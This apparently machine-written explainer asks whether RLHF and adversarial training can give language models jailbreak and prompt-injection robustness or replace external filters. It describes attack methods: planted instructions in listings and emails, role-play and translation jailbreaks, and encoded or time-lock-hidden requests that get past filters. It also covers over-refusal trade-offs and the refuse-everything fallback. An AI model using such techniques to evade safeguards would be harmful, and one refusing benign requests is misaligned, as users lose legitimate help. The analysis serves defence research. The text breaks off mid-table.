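# Can adversarial robustness be trained into language models through rewards and RLHF, instead of relying on external filters?

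## Two places to put a defence: the training objective and the filter

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train commercial models to follow instructions but refuse some of them, such as requests for help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer. Users have tried to get around those limits since chatbots first had them. Models now also browse the web and handle email, so outsiders can try to steer them by planting instructions in what they read. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

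A developer can defend a model through training or with external filters, and most large developers do both. Training can reward the model for resisting attacks, which gives it trained-in robustness, meaning resistance that lies in its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Filters are classifiers that leave the model unchanged but inspect its inputs or outputs and block or reroute them.

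### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to withhold. Suppose a school sets up a model as a maths tutor that gives hints but never final answers. A pupil who asks for the answer gets a hint. Another pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key, and gets the answer. This does little harm, but a jailbreak that gets help with dangerous chemistry works the same way.

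In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for a user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to research apartments. One listing contains text meant to make the assistant recommend that apartment regardless of the user's preferences. If the attack works, the user gets a worse recommendation without knowing why.

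*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, and the usual worry is content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, the attacker works against the user, and the usual damage is a leaked file, a deleted record or an email the user never meant to send. Injections also scale easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

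The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for training because they call for different responses. The model should decline a jailbreak, at least in part, but it should respond to an injection by ignoring the planted text and finishing the task. An assistant that gave up whenever a listing looked suspicious would resist the landlord's planted text, but it would not be much use to the tenant.

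### What RLHF maximises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training a model towards responses that people prefer. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard objective:

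$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the language model in training; $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that supplies the training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's responses to them.
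- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the response.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it stood before RLHF.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the formula: for distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is $\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is zero when they agree.
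- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of drifting from the reference model.

In practice, the penalty on a single response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made it. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made twenty times as likely loses $0.1\times\ln 20$, or about 0.3 points of reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Without it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. But the penalty also has a consequence for security, which shows up in the exact solution of the objective:

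$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward scales the reference model's probabilities up or down but never to zero, so any harmful response the reference model could produce remains possible. If the reference model complies with a harmful request half the time and refuses half the time, and a refusal earns 10 points more, the trained model still complies about once in 22,000 responses with $\beta=1$ and about once in 150 with $\beta=2$. Real training only approximates this solution, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

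A larger difficulty is that the objective is an average over $\mathcal{D}$. If one training prompt in a million is an attack, and failing it lowers the reward on that prompt by 10 points, the average falls by only 0.00001. A change in style that added 0.001 points on every ordinary prompt would affect the average 100 times as much. Optimising the average therefore puts very little weight on fixing the failure, even though an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

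Developers can use refusal training to give harmful requests more weight in the average reward. It rewards the model for declining such requests, or answering them safely, on a given set of prompts. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, failing all of them lowers the average reward by a tenth of a point, which is enough to matter. Prompts outside the set still have no weight in the average, and the model's behaviour on them depends on how well it generalises from the prompts it did see.

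### Letting the attacker choose the prompt

Adversarial training starts from a different objective. In its simplest form it replaces the average over prompts with a minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts the attacker can use, and the attacker picks the one that gives the model the lowest expected reward. The developer then looks for the model with the highest reward in that worst case. The one-in-a-million prompt from the example above now lowers the objective by the full 10 points, because prompts are no longer weighted by how often they occur. Practical versions usually start from a list of harmful requests and let the attacker choose how to disguise them, while the reward depends on whether the response helps with the original request.

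If the inner search were exact, it would guarantee that no prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ could produce a worse value than the one found. But no one can search that thoroughly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible strings of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a single 20-token suffix. A developer who wants fresh attacks throughout training has to use a weaker attack that needs much less compute.

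In practice, adversarial training means training a model on attacks that a search procedure finds against it while it is still learning. In co-training, the search procedure is another model, which learns to attack while the defender learns to resist. Training on previously collected attacks is a different method, although papers sometimes describe it in similar terms. Drawing on a decade of work with image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues argue that training made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

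If every prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ is harmful, a model can also do perfectly on a purely worst-case objective by declining everything. This leads to over-refusal, which Anthropic defines in its June 2026 system card (the test report that comes with a new model) as refusing to respond to benign prompts. Developers therefore mix ordinary requests into training and reward helpful answers to them. A robustness figure means little without a measure of how often the model refuses such requests.

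### Where a filter sits

A filter doesn't change how the model itself responds. An input filter classifies the user's prompt, or a web page or email the model has fetched, before the model acts on it. An output filter classifies the model's response or the action it is about to take. Anthropic combines the two in some of its products for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One layer inspects tool results for planted instructions, and another blocks dangerous tool calls.

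When a filter fires, the simplest systems suppress the output and show a stock refusal. To the user, a false alarm from a filter can look just like over-refusal by the model. Other systems send the request to a different model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters against cyberattacks that block the request, notify the user and have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Anthropic sets these filters to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous.

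A filter can use a model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. A linear probe does little more than compute a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states carry, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they became safety monitors. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs roughly a millionth of the computing power of a separate language-model monitor, according to an estimate cited in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). Developers can also combine a probe with a small external classifier, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does.

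Probes count as filters here because the decision to block happens outside the model's own response behaviour. The distinction is slightly less clear for them than for other filters, since they depend on what the model has learned to represent.

Filters can also be quicker to repair than defences trained into the model. OpenAI describes its monitors as a complement to safety training partly because it can update them quickly against new attacks. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier within about two weeks and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. But anyone who downloads openly released weights can run the model without a filter, so any remaining protection has to come from training.

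### Counting successful attacks

Defences are usually measured by the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals, or test scenarios, on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the goal-level version and shows that the rate also depends heavily on the judge, the model or rule that decides what counts as a success. Training uses judges too, to score or compare responses. Attacks that translated requests into little-used languages had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model applied a stricter rubric. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed had just translated the request back into English.

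The type of attacker matters at least as much. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks made before the defence existed, so a low success rate may mean only that the list is out of date. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting both ways. This defence marks trusted text with special delimiters and instructs the model to attend to it. The static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

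The goal of some tests is instead to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets the threshold at more than three quarters of those requests. Such an attack is far more useful to someone trying to misuse a model than one that happens to work on a single question.

Then there is persistence. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

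$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt to attack a model has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 10 attempts, 63% in 200, and over 99% in 1,000. To keep the risk over 200 attempts down to 1%, the developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 20,000.

Sometimes an attacker can succeed by repeating the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model. With one response per request, the stricter judge found no successes. With 100, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. This is roughly what one would expect if training had made harmful responses unlikely but not impossible, as in the formula for $\pi^*$. Nguyen and colleagues treat that explanation as a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes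 could be incoherent text that the judge misclassified.

However, real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario. Successes against Fable 5.1 were also clustered, though much more frequent. Anthropic found that 9.26% of attempts in coding scenarios succeeded, yet in nine of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed.

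The main reason is that some requests are much easier to break than others. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every request has a 0.5% chance of being broken on each attempt, in which case 200 attempts per request would break 63% of requests. It could also mean that one request in 200 breaks every time and the rest never do, in which case 200 attempts per request would break only 0.5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard to break. At $\alpha=0.4$, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of only 2.5.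 Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's best estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

The attacker can also make attempts depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better on later tries, so a fixed $p$ understates the danger. But repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attack and close the account, which a laboratory test that allows 200 attempts without consequences leaves out.

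### Replacing filters, or needing them less

The question of whether training can replace filters has a strong reading and a modest one. On the strong reading, the developer switches the filters off and relies on the model alone. The relevant evidence is then how well the unfiltered model withstands adaptive attackers who get many tries, and how often it refuses harmless requests. A fairer test than perfection is whether training alone can match training and filters combined, since Anthropic thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and filters fail too.

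On the modest reading, the filters stay and training reduces the number of attacks they have to catch. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If better training cuts the share of attacks that work on the model from 20% to 2%, the share that gets through both layers falls from 1% to 0.1%. This assumes the filter still misses only 5% of the remaining attacks. The gain is smaller if the attacks that still work on the model are also the ones the filter is most likely to miss. A developer could also use some of the gain to loosen the filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests.

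## What theory promises and rules out

The worst-case objective behind adversarial training took its best-known form in work on image classifiers, which a tiny, well-chosen change to a picture can fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

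Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each image, the attacker adds the change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In the main experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every change that moved no pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

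### The guarantee for image classifiers

If the loss on an image stays near zero for the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, no perturbation in that set can fool the network on that image. This follows from the definition of a maximum, so it also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet.

But the guarantee again depends on an exact search, and Mądry and colleagues could only approximate one. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves $\mathcal{S}$. They restarted this search 100,000 times on a handful of images and reached similar losses each time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but allowed that isolated and much worse changes could exist. When they trained with a weaker, one-step attack with a large $\varepsilon$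 instead, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

The guarantee does not determine how low the loss can go. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it scored 87.3% and 45.8%, while a network trained only on ordinary photographs scored 95.2% on unaltered ones. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, much as a language model might refuse every request. Accuracy on the digits also fell sharply when attacks slightly exceeded the $\varepsilon$ used in training, which the guarantee does not cover.

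A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. There is no comparable limit for prompts. An attacker can present a harmful request as fiction, translate it or spread it over a long conversation, and nobody has a formula for the set of all such disguises. The min-max objective therefore defines what success would be for a language model, but does not establish that training can achieve it.

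### A safety theorem for attackers and defenders

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, proved a guarantee for language models by treating safety training as a game. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model learns to play both attacker and defender. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ writes a response $y$, and a judge $r$ scores the pair between $-1$ and $1$. An unsafe response scores $-1$ and a safe one at least 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses:

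$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. According to Theorem 1, the defender's response to any prompt at a Nash equilibrium scores at least zero. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt $x_0$ leads to an unsafe response, which scores $-1$.
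2. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time and hold the defender's average score to $-1$. Since the attacker has no better option than its equilibrium policy, the average at equilibrium must already be $-1$.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything. Refusals score zero, so its average would rise from $-1$ to 0.
4. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching. The prompt $x_0$ therefore cannot exist.

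The attacker never has to have sent $x_0$ during training. If the assumptions hold, the theorem covers every prompt.

The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their responses at random. With sampling, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. On a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends, the defender could meet this bound by giving an unsafe response half the time and an excellent one, worth $+1$, the other half.

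*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proves a stronger version. It uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback response that scores at least zero, then every response the defender might give in this equilibrium also scores at least zero. Otherwise the defender could do better by moving probability from an unsafe response to the fallback.

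This closes the gap, but mostly by assuming what training was supposed to produce, a defender that responds optimally to every prompt. Under that assumption, the attacker no longer plays a role in the proof. Wen and colleagues accept that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by training the two players in alternation.

### What the theorem assumes about training

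Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes a property of an equilibrium, and they do not claim that training will reach one. Proofs of convergence exist for simpler problems. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) proves that its algorithm reaches the robust optimum when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the attack, but neural networks do not meet these conditions.

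Gradient training can fail to reach equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose one player picks a number $u$ to make the product $uv$ small, and the other picks $v$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $u=v=0$. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards, and after 200 steps they are 2.7 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started. Taking turns stops the outward drift in this game, but the players still circle the equilibrium.

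Getting close to equilibrium would help somewhat. Suppose neither player could gain more than 0.01 by switching policy. Repeating the proof with that slack gives an average score of at least $-0.02$ on every prompt. If the defender's safe responses to some prompt are all refusals worth zero, it responds unsafely at most 2% of the time. An attacker who tries 200 times could still have as high as a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Confirming the figure of 0.01 would also require finding the best attack among all possible prompts, which nobody can do.

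The theorem also uses the judge's definition of safety, so a harmful response that the judge passes counts as safe at equilibrium. The attacker has no reason to expose such errors because it earns nothing from them, while the defender gains from any error in its favour.

Self-RedTeam's training objective also rewards both players for following a set format, rewards the attacker for keeping the intent of the request it started from, and applies a KL penalty. In Appendix B.1, Liu and colleagues treat the format and intent rewards as constraints on which policies the players may use, so the payoff itself stays zero-sum. Training replaces these constraints with penalties, which match them exactly only as the penalties grow without limit.

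The appendix leaves out the KL penalty. As the exact solution to the RLHF objective showed, the optimal policy under such a penalty never removes a response completely, but a smaller penalty allows a low-scoring response to become rarer. Liu and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.01. If an unsafe response scores one point less than a refusal, the exact optimum divides its odds relative to the refusal by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. At that setting, harmful responses are far more likely to come from incomplete training than from the penalty.

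### The price of refusing

Step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything without penalty. A developer who wants a useful model will penalise that policy. Appendix B.1 includes a constraint that the defender must not refuse benign queries, and Liu and colleagues write that the theorem still applies "verbatim". Their proof does not support this, because the constraint rules out the always-refuse policy that the proof needs.

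The proof can be repaired if some permitted policy is safe on every prompt. A defender would meet this condition if it could tell harmful requests from benign ones, refused the harmful ones, and answered the benign ones safely.

The argument also holds without the constraint if the reward is suitable. Self-RedTeam's reward has one term for whether the response is harmless and another for whether the model was right to refuse or answer. If the harmlessness term is larger, even a mistaken refusal earns a positive total reward, while every unsafe response earns a negative one. Always refusing is then still a safe but poor fallback.

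Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum setup. They point out that an attacker who gains whenever the defender scores badly can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker instead gains when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a benign one. They argue that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can set its probabilities separately for every input.

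AdvGame has no theorem guaranteeing that every response is safe at equilibrium. Both players' objectives include a KL penalty, which again leaves harmful responses possible. The penalty also keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary human-readable text. For other attacks, Paulus and colleagues suggest classifiers that flag statistically unusual text, which are a type of filter.

Their argument for a unique equilibrium also has a weakness. It lets the defender's best policy depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, but a deployed model sees only the attacker's rewritten version. If a harmful request and a benign one can be rewritten into the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the attacker sends each, so the defender can no longer solve its problem separately from the attacker's.

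### When harmful and benign prompts look the same

In a small game that illustrates that case, two people send a model the same question about opening a lock without a key. One is locked out of her house and the other is planning a burglary. The reward depends on who is asking, but the model receives only the question.

| Model's choice | Benign sender | Harmful sender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer | +1 | −1 |
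| Refuse | −0.5 | 0 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the model refuses. Its average reward is

$$\text{benign: } (1-q)-0.5q = 1-1.5q \qquad\qquad \text{harmful: } -(1-q)=q-1$$

An attacker who wants to lower the reward will send whichever version gives the lower average reward. The model does best when both versions give the same average, which happens at $q=0.8$, where the average reward is $-0.2$. It then refuses 80% of the time, so it still answers 20% of the harmful requests. The attacker's best mix is 60% harmful requests and 40% benign ones.

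If refusing a benign request costs nothing, the model can refuse every time and guarantee itself a reward of zero. This is the situation that Theorem 1 assumes. With a cost of $c$, the best refusal rate is $2/(2+c)$:

| Cost of refusing a benign request | Refusal rate | Harmful requests answered | Average reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | −0.20 |
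| 1 | 67% | 33% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | −0.50 |

If training penalizes refusing benign requests at all, the model will answer some harmful ones. A larger penalty for answering harmful requests lowers the share it answers, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. With penalties of 0.5 for refusing a benign request and 10 for answering a harmful one, the model answers about 4% of harmful requests.

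In real use, the attacker does not control how many benign users ask the same question. Suppose 5% of the people who send it have harmful aims. With the original rewards, answering earns 0.9 on average and refusing loses 0.475, so the model maximizes its reward by answering everyone, including the people with harmful aims. Refusing becomes the better choice only when more than 60% of senders have harmful aims. A developer may think this is the right policy for questions about locks but set a much higher penalty for answering harmful requests about pathogens.

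A third kind of response can remove the conflict. Suppose suggesting a locksmith earns 0.3 with the benign sender and 0 with the harmful one. The model can then give that response every time and never score below zero. The theorem requires a response that is safe and unpenalised on every prompt, and a partial answer can meet that condition where a refusal does not. Better training could also help the model distinguish subtly different prompts. But if the text is identical, a filter given only the text cannot tell the senders apart either. That would take other information, such as their account histories.

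### Behaviour that training leaves possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a limit on training by considering what it leaves in the model. They write the probabilities that the model gives to text as a mixture of a well-behaved component $P_+$ and an ill-behaved one $P_-$:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the ill-behaved component, $P_-$, before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score between $-1$ and $+1$, and the average score of sentences from $P_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence from $P_-$ adds at least $d$ on average to the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under $P_-$ and its probability under $P_+$.

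Under these assumptions, for any small tolerance $\tau$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\tau$. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\tau}+\ln 4\right)$$

The prompt works like evidence about which component produced the conversation. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds of that component by roughly $e^d$, so a few such sentences can outweigh even a tiny $w$. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\ln(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With $\tau=0.1$, these values give a bound of about one to seven sentences. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences at $d=5$.

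To test the mechanism, the researchers used Llama 2 13B chat, an older open model trained with RLHF. They had no way to extract an ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show an unwanted behaviour and used the copy's text to prompt the original. The original model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, roughly as predicted, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would give dangerous technical help.

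They also estimated that $d$ was about five times larger after RLHF than before. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt.

In this framework, the model's own refusals during a conversation are evidence for its well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more. Generating $n$ responses and returning the best-behaved one also helps, but it adds only $(\ln n)/d$ sentences to the bound, or about 1.4 for a thousand responses at $d=5$. This result assumes the system must return one of the responses, so it doesn't cover a filter that can block all of them.

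Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as applying to any behaviour that keeps a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model's ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt and to stay distinguishable from the rest of the model. The improbable harmful responses that a KL penalty leaves scattered through a model do not necessarily form such a component. If adversarial training taught a model to recover and refuse however badly a conversation had gone, the theorem would no longer apply. Theory alone cannot settle whether training achieves this.

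*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a different kind of limit, the best that any training algorithm could do with a fixed base model and a fixed reward, assuming the reward model is ideal. Developers can use this limit to judge how close current methods are to the optimum, but it doesn't describe how a model behaves on its worst prompt.

### Limits on filters

There are also impossibility results for filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that run much faster than the model they protect and cannot inspect its weights. They proved that for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

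The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In a standard version, the solver squares a number $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Someone who knows the prime factors of $n$ can take a shortcut. For example, with $n=77$, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16, but the puzzle's maker, who knows that $77=7\times 11$, can work out that two squarings give the same result. With very large primes, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

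In the proof, the attacker encodes a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices that generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so blocking strange-looking text would not help.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the model recovers the hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the request inside. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may look contrived. They reply that a filter imposed by an outside body would need to work on every model, and that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a particular commercial model behaves this way.

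However, filters do have less computing power than the models they protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers wrote requests in a simple code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the requests, but the models could, and they gave the forbidden information.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, adds a small test of two open filters. Without any encoding, 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard and 79% got past ShieldGemma. With the most effective of five simple encodings, the figures rose to 88% and 92%. These rates cover only the input filter, and an attack succeeds only if the model then decodes the request and complies.

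The theorem about output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. But it assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the text, as with a business plan whose damage appears only years later. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognise. The theorem therefore does not rule out a filter that catches plainly written instructions for making a weapon. The claim in Quanta's headline that AI protections will always have holes is broader than the proofs establish.

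Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgment. This gives some theoretical support to trained-in robustness, because a model that can decode a request has enough computing power to judge the decoded version. But the theorem does not show that training will make the model judge it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure called mismatched generalisation, in which a model understands a rare language or an encoding that its safety training never covered. Encoded requests can then get past the model's refusals for much the same reason they get past a filter.

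The proof about prompt filters does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, although running one would be expensive. It also does not apply to a probe that uses the model's activations, because the model has already decoded the prompt. The probe would still have to recognise the harmful request in those activations, and the theory does not guarantee that it can.

Later theoretical work has similar gaps. Under specific mathematical assumptions, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves an impossibility result for wrappers that defend a model against prompt injection. The result does not cover training-time defences or discontinuous filters. A filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through unchanged is normally discontinuous.

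Villa and colleagues view building a system from separate parts more favourably. They split the goal into helpfulness and harmlessness, and prove that a developer can reason about the security of the whole system by analysing each part. They do not provide a secure harmlessness module, so their proof is consistent with the finding that some filters cannot exist.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that even perfect compliance with an output policy would not guarantee safety, because a blocked output might contain information that someone needs to recognise or respond to danger. The theorem behind this argument counts strings and does not show that any of them contain such information. A trained model's refusals could also withhold information of this kind, and a reward that treats every refusal as harmless does not account for that.

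## Experiments that reward safe behaviour on a fixed set of prompts

Theory has not settled whether training can make a model safe on every prompt, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In the simplest experiments, developers collect prompts before training and reward the model for responding to them safely, and no attacker adapts while the model learns. Since 2022, developers have mainly changed how they define and score a safe response.

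### Human ratings and written principles

Early safety training relied on red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. In an April 2022 paper from Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke a model and compare its responses for harmfulness. Crowdworkers also compared responses for helpfulness, and the researchers trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced later that year, replaced the human judgements about harm with a model's. The model criticised and rewrote its responses to red-team prompts according to a short list of principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices supplied the harmlessness data for the reward model.

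Both kinds of feedback can be imprecise. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. Human annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

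### Rewards built from rules

Mu and colleagues break a safety policy into small yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A grader, which is itself a language model, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method adds these estimates to the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

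- $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the response.
- $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model, here one trained only on helpfulness.
- $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the response contains disallowed content.
- $w_i$ is the weight on that number.

The researchers fit the weights on synthetic responses whose correct ranking follows from the policy. The weights are so few that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

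They also tried setting the weights by hand, which makes for an easy example. An ideal response earned 1 point, an acceptable one with flaws in style earned a third of a point, and one with disallowed content lost 1 point. Suppose a user asks for malware and the helpfulness model gives the scores in the second column:

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with rule scores × 10 |
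|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10.50 |
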